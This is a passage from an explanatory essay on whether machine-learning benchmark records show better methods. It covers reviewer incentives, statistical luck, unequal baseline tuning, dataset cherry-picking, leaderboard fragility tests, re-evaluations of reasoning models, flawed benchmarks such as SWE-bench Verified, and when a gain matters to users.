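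Researchers may adopt methods for reasons other than benchmark records. Seven of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose language models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and others they trusted. One language researcher estimated that 90% of the models they chose had been recommended to them. All eight were skeptical of leaderboards, and five had barely known that such rankings existed. Those who consulted rankings used them to narrow their options before trying a few models themselves. A model that sets a record may well be the one that colleagues recommend, but a high rank alone wasn't enough for this small group to choose a model.

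### Why a hurried reviewer turns to the results table

Checking a record takes far less time and expertise than judging the idea behind it, so reviewers who are short of either may be tempted to rely on the results table. The objection that a method fails to beat the state of the art also sounds objective and is hard to dispute.

Reviewers seem to be in a hurry. Kargaran and colleagues found that ICLR's 2025 reviewers had about three weeks to write their reviews, and that activity peaked in the last two days. About 75% of scores stayed the same after the authors replied, and reviewers took part in the discussion for only about half of the reviews. An author who gets a low score because of the results table may therefore have little chance of changing the reviewer's mind.

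Critics in language research also blame the way conferences assign papers to reviewers. ACL and its sister conferences adopted a shared reviewing system in 2021. In its early form, software assigned papers with little correction by hand, and the system dropped the subject areas in which specialists had handled papers from their own field. It also required all authors, including students, to review. The system received about 3,000 papers in November 2021 alone. In 1999, EMNLP received about a tenth as many, and one organizer sorted them all into subcommittees by hand in two days.

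The critics argue that authors adapted to the chance of getting a reviewer who neither knows nor cares about their subject. Such authors need an argument that works on anybody, such as a record. An unqualified reviewer may also avoid taking a position by giving a middling score, which is often enough to get a paper rejected when most submissions fail.

The ICLR data support only part of this argument, the claim that expert reviewers were scarce. Wang and colleagues cite a count in which 47% of ICLR's reviewers in 2020 had not published in the related areas. Reviewers with the least confidence in their own judgment were also more generous that year, giving an average score of 4.7, compared with 3.7 from the most confident. Reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 6 or 8, and ICLR accepted about a quarter of submissions, so an average of 4.7 could still mean rejection for many papers. These studies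 did not test whether less confident reviewers rely more on the results table, which is the part of the argument that matters most here.

Some conferences now tell reviewers not to reject a paper only because it falls short of the state of the art. This suggests that organizers think reviewers reject papers for this reason often enough to need a warning.

### Why authors prefer small, safe gains

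Authors who expect reviewers to use this shortcut will take it into account when choosing a project. Suppose that a paper with a record has a chance *a* of acceptance, a paper without one has a chance *b*, and a project has a chance *p* of producing a record. The chance that the project leads to a publication is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

If reviewers reward records, a paper that sets one is more likely to be accepted than a paper that doesn't, and researchers can improve their chances by choosing projects that are likely to set one. This calculation leaves out how much the field would gain from the project.

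As an invented example, suppose a paper has a 45% chance of publication if it sets a record and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A small change to the current record holder with an 80% chance of setting a new record would then have a 40% chance of publication. An unfamiliar idea with a 10% chance of a record would have a 22.5% chance of publication. Suppose also that the unfamiliar idea, if it works, would be worth 20 times as much to other researchers as the small change. Its expected value to them would be 2.5 times as high, but an author who needs a publication should still choose the small change.

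The result depends on reviewers treating the two projects alike when neither sets a record. The ICLR studies give some reason to doubt this, because complaints about originality weighed so heavily on reviewers' scores. If reviewers accepted the unfamiliar idea 40% of the time without a record, the author would have no reason to avoid it. The pull toward small gains is therefore strong only if reviewers give much weight to records and little to originality when the benchmark score is low. The ICLR studies don't measure either weight precisely enough to show how strong the pull is.

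Authors also differ in how much they need the next publication. A professor with a secure job can spend three years on a difficult idea and may win a prize if it succeeds, but a PhD student who needs several papers to graduate can't wait that long. Critics of SOTA-chasing, the practice of producing papers that report a record but add little of lasting value, see this pressure to publish as one of its root causes. They say a few senior people used to set the field's direction, when Charles Wayne's speech contests at DARPA served a long-term plan and established researchers had more influence over what conferences valued.

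Later, research direction came increasingly from public leaderboards and from lists of the most downloaded models and datasets. On these lists a student's click counts as much as a textbook author's, and there are far more students. A student looking for a project could open Papers with Code, pick a benchmark, and see what score a paper needed to beat. Critics want senior researchers to offer students a better alternative. That might bring back long-term planning, but it would also return power to a small group. DARPA once funded symbolic AI researchers freely, and their example is a reason not to rely too much on senior researchers' judgment.

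### Records that most researchers can't set

Earning credit by setting a record is becoming harder for anyone outside a large company. Oh tested how stable rankings are using the leading models from ten public leaderboards, and reports that models from well-resourced organizations dominate the top positions. Oh didn't sort the entries by who made them or whether they came with a reviewed paper, so the exact share is unknown. But a university group can rarely train a model large enough to compete with those from well-resourced organizations.

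When companies hold the top scores, much of the credit for a record no longer depends on peer review. A company can announce its score when it releases a model and gain customers and publicity even if no conference accepts a paper about it. Reviewers may still expect academic researchers to include the company's model in their comparisons. One researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, which the researcher couldn't afford. "I don't think it's fair," the researcher said, comparing their own resources with Google's.

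This may be one reason a smaller share of abstracts at CVPR and ACL now mention the state of the art. Authors who can't set a record on a famous benchmark have to offer something else. But over the same years the share rose at NeurIPS and ICML, where authors face the same large companies, so this can't be the whole explanation. Authors can also still claim records in narrower contests, such as those among models of the same size or on specialized tasks the companies have ignored.

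One language researcher in the interviews avoided the crowded benchmarks and looked for small areas where the leading models did badly, expecting to find new research there. Such a project still depends on benchmark scores, but uses them to find a problem worth working on. The researchers could earn credit for explaining why the best models fail, even if their own method never tops a leaderboard.

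## How often does a claimed record show a better method?

Nobody knows how often a record score is correct but the method behind it is no better than its rivals. Finding out would mean rerunning the experiments in thousands of papers. Researchers have instead re-evaluated methods in a few areas, with widely varying results. Simple calculations also show how a method can come first without being better.

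Woods (2018) says in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* that researchers who publish a win over the state of the art imply that the paper's innovation caused the higher score and would also help on similar tasks. In the invented results table, the new idea should account for the 80 extra street signs and also help a program read, say, shop signs. But luck or extra tuning can also raise a score, and the gain may not carry over to anything else if the researchers happened to pick a dataset that suits their method.

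### Twenty equal methods and one winner

Suppose 20 groups each build an image-recognition method, and every one of the 20 has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. The groups test them on 1,000 photographs. Each score will miss 80% by a little, because 1,000 photographs are only a sample. The typical size of the miss is the standard error,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Any one method is as likely to score too high as too low, but the leaderboard puts the highest score on top. If the errors are independent, the largest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the center. The best of the 20 methods should therefore score about 82.4%, and lead the runner-up by about 0.6 points. Its authors could truthfully claim a record with a method no better than the one that came last.

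The groups could also publish one after another. The first score is a record by default, the second method has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The state of the art on the leaderboard would probably rise two or three times even though the methods had not improved.

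In practice, chance produces smaller gaps than this because all the methods are tested on the same photographs. If the test set happens to contain many blurred photographs, all 20 scores fall and their order stays much the same. Only photographs that one method gets right and the other gets wrong create a gap between their scores. If method A alone is right on b photographs and method B alone is right on c, A's lead is (b − c)/n. For two equally good methods, the standard error of that lead is about √(b + c)/n.

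If two methods at 80% made independent errors, they would disagree on about 320 of the 1,000 photographs, and the standard error of the lead would be 1.8 points. If they disagree on only 100, the standard error falls to 1.0 point. If all 20 methods share errors to that extent, the expected best score drops from 82.4% to about 81.3%. Some overlap is realistic. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) noticed that convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

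The same formula applies to the invented results table. On Signs, the new method leads by 80 photographs out of 10,000. Even if the two methods made errors independently, they would disagree on about 1,200 photographs, and the standard error would be about 35. The lead is more than twice that, so luck is an unlikely explanation, unless the group tried 20 variants and reported only the best. On Birds, the old method leads by two photographs. If the methods disagree on 50, the standard error is about seven, so the lead is almost no evidence that the old method is better.

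This calculation covers only the luck of which photographs are in the test set. Training the same method twice from different random starting points also gives different scores. Oh cites earlier work in which variation from data sampling, the choice of settings and the construction of the test set was often about as large as the improvements papers reported.

### Tuning the new method and neglecting the old one

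Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a network is and how quickly it adjusts to each example. Authors have much more reason to search for the settings that suit their own method than for those that suit the baselines they hope to beat.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists the failure to identify the source of a gain as one of four bad habits in the field. Its main example is a study in which Melis and colleagues compared programs that predict the next word in a text. Several papers had credited their improvements to complex new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned everything equally well, the best performer was a plain long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that had hardly changed since 1997, so the records had come from better tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt think the community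 might have learned more from the details of that tuning than from the designs that distracted from it.

They suspect that reviewers' preference for technical novelty encourages this. An author who makes five changes and skips the ablations appears to have done more work than one who shows that a single change produced the whole gain. But they don't treat ablation as a cure, because it can take too much computing time and a researcher can also learn why a method works by studying its errors.

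Recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, are a well-documented case. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that used deep learning to produce ranked lists of recommendations. They found 18 and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They reran each method on its original data, with the settings its authors had recommended, and compared it with simple baselines. They tuned each baseline with an automatic search that tried 35 combinations of settings. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one of these baselines. The seventh beat them all, but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

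One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN). The CMN paper reported that the method beat every baseline on every measure, but did not say how the baselines were tuned. The test hides one item that each user liked and checks whether the program puts it among its top five recommendations. The table gives the percentage of users for whom it did on each of three datasets.

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
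|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular items, same list for everyone | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
| UserKNN (items that similar users liked) | 82.1 | 68.9 | 35.1 |
| ItemKNN (items similar to those the user liked) | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| RP³β (random steps between users and items) | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

CMN lost narrowly to all three personalized baselines on the first two datasets. On Epinions it beat them, but a list of the most popular items beat CMN by 12 points. The original paper had not included that baseline.

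*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) covered 26 papers, and the team could reproduce 12 of them. Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbors beat eight of the 12. After the team added established linear models to the comparison, only one of the 12 clearly beat the non-neural baselines, and only on one dataset. The study extends an earlier one, and the two overlap, so their counts are not independent.

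These results don't show that 11 in 12 recommender papers lacked a better method, because 14 of the 26 could not be rerun and those might be better or worse. The neural methods were also compared with many baselines, and the best of many baselines benefits from some of the same luck as the best of 20 equal methods. Still, the original papers claimed substantial progress over the state of the art, so a tuned method from the 1990s should not have been hard to beat.

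Weak baselines can persist for years. If the first neural method in an area was never compared with a tuned nearest-neighbor program, and researchers compare later methods only with earlier neural ones, a series of records can accumulate without anyone checking whether the neural methods beat the simpler program. Good baselines may also attract little attention. RP³β and a close relative appeared at leading conferences, need little computation and often recommend well, yet Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that researchers seldom cited them or compared against them.

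Similar complaints have come from other areas. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the improvements reported in research on text search "don't add up". *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together. Inflated gains often came from unfair comparisons, such as those between methods that used different underlying networks, according to a summary of the work in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024). Feedback from the test set made the problem worse.

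### Choosing where to compete

Even with equal tuning and no luck, a method can look best if researchers test it on datasets where it does well. Roque and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets can favor a method in forecasting, where a program predicts the next values in a series such as monthly sales or hourly traffic. Papers in this area typically report results on three to six datasets. The team ran 13 well-known methods, seven classical and six neural, on a wider collection of common datasets, then looked for the subset that made each method look best.

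With a well-chosen set of four datasets, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first, and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, more than half could come first and 92% could make the top three. Even with six, 77% could make the top three. Informer, a neural method, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but a well-chosen set of five could have made it look the best. The classical methods were generally steadier.

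Roque and colleagues measured what authors could do rather than what they did. Their term "cherry-picking" covers any small, unrepresentative selection, including an accidental one. An author who picks four datasets at random, before seeing any results, is much less likely to make a mediocre method look best than one who searches for four that favor it. But readers usually can't tell which happened. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) quotes a paper that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets without giving a reason for leaving out the rest.

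To show how much the choice of datasets can distort a comparison, the same article introduces a deliberately poor method of comparing two series, which discards the first quarter of each and measures the distance between what remains. The method does poorly across the whole archive, but it beat the baseline on all 20 datasets that the archive's maintainers picked for this demonstration.

A standard benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, so authors can't choose their own, but someone still has to choose them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how much that choice matters on SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of eight language tasks. It recomputed the ranking of about 55 models for every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. The top three or top five varied even more, with almost 60 of the 70 sets giving a different order.

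Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on whether the community happened to adopt tasks that suit it. In areas without standard benchmarks, such as recommender systems, they warn that researchers can "make their own luck" by fitting the test to the method. The SuperGLUE result is more reassuring. About 50 of the models could not come first under any choice of four tasks, so the choice mainly affected which of a few strong models won.

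### Three tests of a lead

Readers can check some of this from the numbers a paper or leaderboard already reports. Oh proposes three tests for the claim that model A is better than model B across k datasets. Let δᵢ be A's lead over B on dataset i (negative where B does better), and let δ̄ be the average lead.

The effect size compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from one dataset to another:

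d = δ̄ / s, where s is the standard deviation of the δᵢ.

The win rate is the share of datasets on which A does better:

WR = (number of datasets with δᵢ > 0) / k.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would erase A's lead:

BP = (fewest datasets to remove before B catches up or overtakes) / k.

Suppose method A beats method B by 6 points on one dataset and loses by 0.5 points on each of four others. A's average lead is 0.8 points, so it would take first place on a leaderboard that ranks by average score. But its win rate is only 0.2. Removing the dataset where A wins leaves B ahead by half a point, so the breakdown point is also 0.2. The effect size is about 0.28.

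Oh counts a comparison as fragile if its effect size or breakdown point is 0.2 or less, or if its win rate is 0.6 or less. The example passes on effect size but fails the other two tests. Oh applied the tests to every pair of models among the top 20 on each of ten leaderboards, or among 14 models where there were fewer than 20.

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Datasets or tasks | Fragile pairs (%) |
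|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models, exam questions | 57 | 39.5 |
| Open VLM | Models that read images and text | 29 | 42.1 |
| LiveBench | Language models, regularly updated questions | 21 | 44.2 |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 45.8 |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 53.7 |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58.4 |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several classes | 8 | 58.9 |
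| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two classes | 30 | 61.1 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 61.5 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 74.7 |

In total, 891 of the 1,702 comparisons are fragile, or about 52%. Oh's headline claim that more than half of the comparisons fail at least one test is correct for this pooled total, but the rate is below half on four of the ten leaderboards. These figures contradict Oh's other claim that the rates stay above 50% on all ten even with looser thresholds.

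The ten are not fully separate either. Three are parts of TabArena, and the last two rows use the same forecasting models on the same data, differing only in the metric. Squaring the errors gives a few very bad forecasts much more weight, which raised the rate from 61.5% to 74.7%.

Oh acknowledges that the thresholds are a choice. Oh took the 0.2 thresholds for effect size and breakdown point from conventions in statistics, and set the win rate below the 0.75 that earlier authors had recommended. Lowering the required win rate to 0.5 only modestly reduces the share of pairs counted as fragile, to between 35% and 75%. Counting a pair as fragile only if it failed all three tests would reduce that share much further.

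A fragile lead can still be real. The effect size compares a lead with the differences between tasks, not with measurement error, so a benchmark that mixes very different tasks will produce small effect sizes even if every score is exact. A model that is far better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else would have a fragile lead under Oh's tests. That is a good reason not to call the model better in general, but it doesn't cast doubt on the scores.

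The results differ in places under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard significance test that checks whether one model tends to beat another across tasks. On HELM MMLU, 75% of the model pairs differed significantly, compared with 9% on the speech leaderboard, which has only eight datasets. Some leads on small benchmarks may therefore be real but impossible to confirm.

On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. The ranking separates strong models from middling ones fairly well, but it is much less reliable among the models competing for first place, where the leader was only 0.07 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Adding more tasks didn't help. When Oh sampled seven of the 57 subjects, 30% of the top-20 pairs were fragile, compared with 39% on the full set.

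### Re-testing language models that reason

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many groups published ways to make small language models better at mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested a number of these models under the same conditions and found all of the problems described above.

Many of the original papers relied on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students. It has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Language models also generate text partly at random, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices. Changing only the seed moved some models' scores on AIME'24 by as much as 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to eight points. A paper that reports one run on one machine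 could therefore claim a substantial improvement without changing the model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs per model on the small benchmarks and used the best settings they could find for each model. They first tested models that other groups had built from a small version of R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME'24. Three models called Open-RS, whose makers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of which was a significant improvement.

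Of the nine models in this group, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, with 37.0% on AIME'24. Two others gained much more on AIME'24 than on the following year's problems, AIME'25, which suggests that their makers had fitted them to the older test. The makers of two of the nine prioritized shorter answers over accuracy, so it is unsurprising that those two failed to beat the starting model.

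The results were better for models that started from a less trained base. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the method Oat-Zero raised a small model's score from 51.7% to 73.5%, far more than chance could explain. But the company that made the base model already offered a version trained to follow instructions, which anyone could download and which scored 74.7%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, held up best. OpenThinker, built this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. It also improved on the other benchmarks. Its successor, OpenThinker2, reached 53.0% on AIME'24 but did worse than the first OpenThinker on three benchmarks that its makers had left out of their announcement. On MATH500, for instance, the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6%.

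This re-evaluation covered small models from early 2025, and a gain that isn't statistically significant on 30 problems could still be real. Even so, the results show that a careful re-test can separate solid gains from doubtful ones. Some of the claimed progress was real, but readers of the original papers would have had trouble telling which gains to trust.

### Faults in the test and the software around it

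The problems described so far came from how people used sound benchmarks, but a benchmark can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, using automatic checks on each fix. Companies competed for the best score on it until February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, auditors examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, focusing on ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct fixes. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

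The two faults make high scores hard to interpret. On the faulty problems, a model can fail with a correct fix, or pass by remembering the original fix from its training data. Near the top of the leaderboard, where models have already solved most of the sound problems, a new record could therefore come from better memory of the answers, without any improvement in programming. The ranking might still be correct if every model had seen the same problems, but outsiders usually can't check what a company used for training.

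The score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the task to a model and manages its memory between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

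Both scores are accurate, and both are far above the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached in July. Astra holds the record with either harness, though the size of its lead depends on which one is used. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because comparing 99.9% with 30.2% would credit the model with gains from the software around it. A user who can run Astra with OpenAI's software might reasonably care more about the higher number.

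### Why the order of models can still hold

The strongest evidence that records reflect better methods comes from ImageNet, the most famous benchmark. Researchers had tested methods on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs for almost ten years, so there were statistical reasons to suspect that they had fitted their methods to those particular pictures. To check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets from the same sources, following the original labeling instructions, and used them to test a decade's worth of published models.

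Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between old and new scores on ImageNet very well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old photographs should score 68.6% on the new ones, and one that scores 81% should score 69.7%. Each extra point on the old test corresponds to slightly more than a point on the new one, compared with 1.69 points for CIFAR-10.

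A drop like this could have come from chance, from years of tuning to the old photographs, or from a difference between the old and new photographs. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, chance explains at most about one percentage point. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, because more of their improvement would have been specific to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues found that later models gained more on the new test.

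"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new test photographs were slightly harder than the originals. When the researchers chose the photographs on which human labelers agreed most, accuracy rose to about two percentage points above the original scores. Their method could not rule out that reuse of the original test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but that would not change the models' ranking.

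Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the re-evaluations of recommenders and reasoning models comes from how far apart the compared methods are. Recht and colleagues compared models across a decade, from AlexNet at 56.5% to the leader at 82.9%, while a claimed record compares two methods next to each other at the top of the ranking. On their new ImageNet test, AlexNet stayed near the bottom, but the leader on the old test fell to third, and the fourth-place model, which had trailed it by 0.4 points, rose to first.

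Small real gains can add up even when nobody can confirm them one at a time. Suppose that each of ten successive methods improves on the last by a true 0.3 points, and that the standard error of a comparison is one point. In a fresh test, any method would outscore its immediate predecessor only about 62% of the time, but the tenth would outscore the original method, which is three points worse, more than 99% of the time. On this benchmark, it could be reasonable to doubt each record and still trust the overall trend.

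The tests also differ in size and in who chooses them. ImageNet scores came from 50,000 photographs and AIME'24 scores from 30 problems. Everyone in image recognition used ImageNet, whereas recommender-system researchers chose their own datasets, metrics and baselines. A one-point lead means much more on a large, shared test. Recht and colleagues changed the photographs but kept the task, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding by Roque and colleagues that the ranking of forecasting methods changes from one dataset to another.

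A ranking that holds up on a new test set also doesn't show why one model is better than another. Recht and colleagues tested published models on new photographs without changing their size, training data or tuning, so a model that had set its record through better tuning would have kept its place. Melis and colleagues found that well-tuned LSTMs predicted text better than the newer designs that had claimed the records. A new test set would probably have confirmed that, but only a comparison with equal tuning could show that the new designs didn't deserve the credit.

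## When is a benchmark gain an important result?

A record can pass every check in the previous section and still make little difference to anyone. The checks may establish that a new method reads street signs better than the old one, and that neither luck nor unequal tuning explains the gain. For the higher score itself to be important, it has to measure the ability the authors have in mind, and that ability has to matter outside the test. The work also has to change what other people can do or understand.

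### From a score to an ability

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen describes benchmarks as proxies. Researchers can't test a program on every input it will receive, so they test it on a sample and take a good score as evidence of a wider ability, though how much wider is disputed.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that some benchmarks cannot support the claims people make with them. They compare ImageNet and GLUE to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but it has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. One of ImageNet's creators called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", and GLUE's makers offered it as a test of general-purpose language understanding.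 Raji and colleagues would expect the tasks in a test of general ability to be chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they think both benchmarks are collections of whatever was easy to get.

Raji and colleagues accept that ImageNet and GLUE are useful, but object to calling them general. They contrast these benchmarks with the speech and translation contests for which DARPA adopted the common task method. In those contests the test closely resembled the job, because a program that transcribes more words correctly in a test is doing what its users want.

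Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from score to ability into two steps. The first, from ImageNet to other collections of photographs, requires evidence that results carry over, and the stable rankings across datasets provide some. The second, from those collections to image classification as a whole, also requires an argument that the labels, photographs and metric represent that task well. ImageNet supports this step less well, because about 20% of its photographs have more than one plausible label and the benchmark accepts only one.

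The ImageNet competition's top-5 rule allowed for photographs that show several objects by counting a program as correct if any of its five guesses matched the label. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is correct, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier is wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street. When researchers used expert labels that allowed several answers per photograph, the gains from one model to the next shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

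Raji and colleagues therefore have a strong objection to the word "general" but a weaker one to the ranking. A program can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Nguyen cites a well-known study in which image classifiers were much better at recognizing cows on grass than on a beach. A record score on photographs of cows in fields could partly reflect skill at recognizing grass.

Whether a benchmark measures the intended ability is especially doubtful when researchers borrow its dataset from another task. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch describes a study he published with three colleagues in 2021. They used Papers with Code to trace dataset use in tens of thousands of papers from about 130 research communities, each working on one task. Many communities concentrated on a few datasets, and the concentration had increased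 since 2015. Communities created datasets for their own tasks, but their papers tended to use borrowed ones. Language researchers created more of their own and borrowed less.

Koch gives the cost of new datasets as one reason researchers borrow datasets made for other purposes. Another is that they may need a widely recognized dataset for others to take their paper seriously, even if they know of a more suitable one. The study did not test whether borrowing distorted any findings, but it does show that many researchers would need to explain why a dataset made for one purpose measures success at another.

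### From an ability to a use

Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, examined 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference. Experiments appeared in 148 of them, and 55 used datasets from the UC Irvine archive. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from, and reviewers did not ask whether a gain would matter to people in that field. Wagstaff wrote that researchers had spent years competing to build the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

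Wagstaff also objected to treating a percentage point as equally valuable on every problem. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Averaging scores across datasets hides this difference. She preferred to measure the money, lives or time saved. In one of her examples, a system could have detected half of the cases of babies short of oxygen before birth, early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. Doctors might value such a system highly if they would otherwise miss those cases, even though a 50% detection rate would look poor on many leaderboards.

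A defender of the Irvine datasets could reply that machine learning researchers use irises to study methods, much as geneticists use fruit flies to study heredity. Wagstaff thought artificial datasets were more useful for that purpose, since researchers who generate their own data know exactly how they did it. This is only a partial answer, because artificial data can leave out the irregularities that make real problems hard. But the defense works only if researchers learn something about the method, and they may not learn much from a table of accuracies.

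Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to describe the gap between a score and its value. Utility is the benefit that a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as an unusual consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare it with a person who wants to use the model:

leaderboard utility = g(rank)

user utility = h(accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness, …)

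Improving one quality in the second formula while the others stay the same never leaves the user worse off. The first formula changes only when one model overtakes another. Suppose a simple word-sequence method scores 78% on a task, an LSTM 81%, and the state of the art 92%. Someone who needs a program for a cheap phone might be happy with a small model that scores 85%, but that model would not set a record.

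A model can also hold a record and be useless to most people. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example is GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It set records on several tasks, but researchers could not fully reproduce it, and access was restricted.

People build smaller, faster models even without this reward. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Usefulness at the time of publication can also be a poor guide to importance. Few people could use GPT-3 when it set a record in 2020, but that record was an early sign of the large language models that companies now sell access to and many people use every day.

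In the invented results table, the new method makes eight fewer mistakes than the old one on every 1,000 street signs. Suppose each mistake costs a user c dollars, and the new method costs k dollars more to run on 1,000 photographs. Switching saves money if 8c is greater than k. A map company that spends $20 on correcting each wrong sign could pay up to $160 more per 1,000 photographs. Someone sorting holiday pictures might not pay anything extra, even though both users would see the same score of 94.0 on the leaderboard.

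### From one result to other people's work

A method can be useful without giving other researchers anything to build on, and a method that nobody can use yet may influence a whole field. The table below compares benchmark records with importance in cases with some evidence.

| | Important | Little visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Set a record** | The Transformer (2017), AlphaFold | The best iris and mushroom classifiers |
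| **Set no record** | Generative adversarial networks (2014) | Probably many of the papers that nobody remembers |

"Attention Is All You Need" reported record scores in machine translation. The Transformer, which it introduced, is important because others made it the standard design for language models and later adapted it to predict protein structures with AlphaFold. The clearest evidence of AlphaFold's own importance is the Nobel Prize.

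A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper introducing the idea did not claim to produce better samples than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be "quite strong enough" for the conference. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning, which is the main evidence here of its importance.

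Examples for the right-hand column are harder to find. Wagstaff saw no effect of iris and mushroom classifiers on the sciences that supplied the data, but machine learning researchers may have learned something from them. ICLR rejected 24,900 submissions between 2017 and 2025, and 71% of them never reappeared in a preprint repository or another index. Many of that 71% probably belong in the last cell, for papers with neither a record nor an influence, though some may have claimed records.

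A paper's place in this table can also change. The LSTM appeared in 1997 and gathered citations slowly while the field moved to support vector machines, so someone filling in the table in 2003 might have put it among the papers with little effect. LSTMs later powered voice assistants. In hindsight, it is easy to think a successful paper's value was always obvious and to forget similar papers that had no lasting effect.

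A best score can also be important because it is low. The best of the 160 models in the Fragile Families Challenge scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether somebody had been laid off. A perfect score was 1, and guessing the average would score 0. The models predicted too poorly to be useful, but the result gave sociologists a reason to ask whether such outcomes are predictable at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the low scores would show a limit on predictability only if researchers could rule out other causes, such as too little data or missing information about the families.

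### Can reviewers or records identify influential papers?

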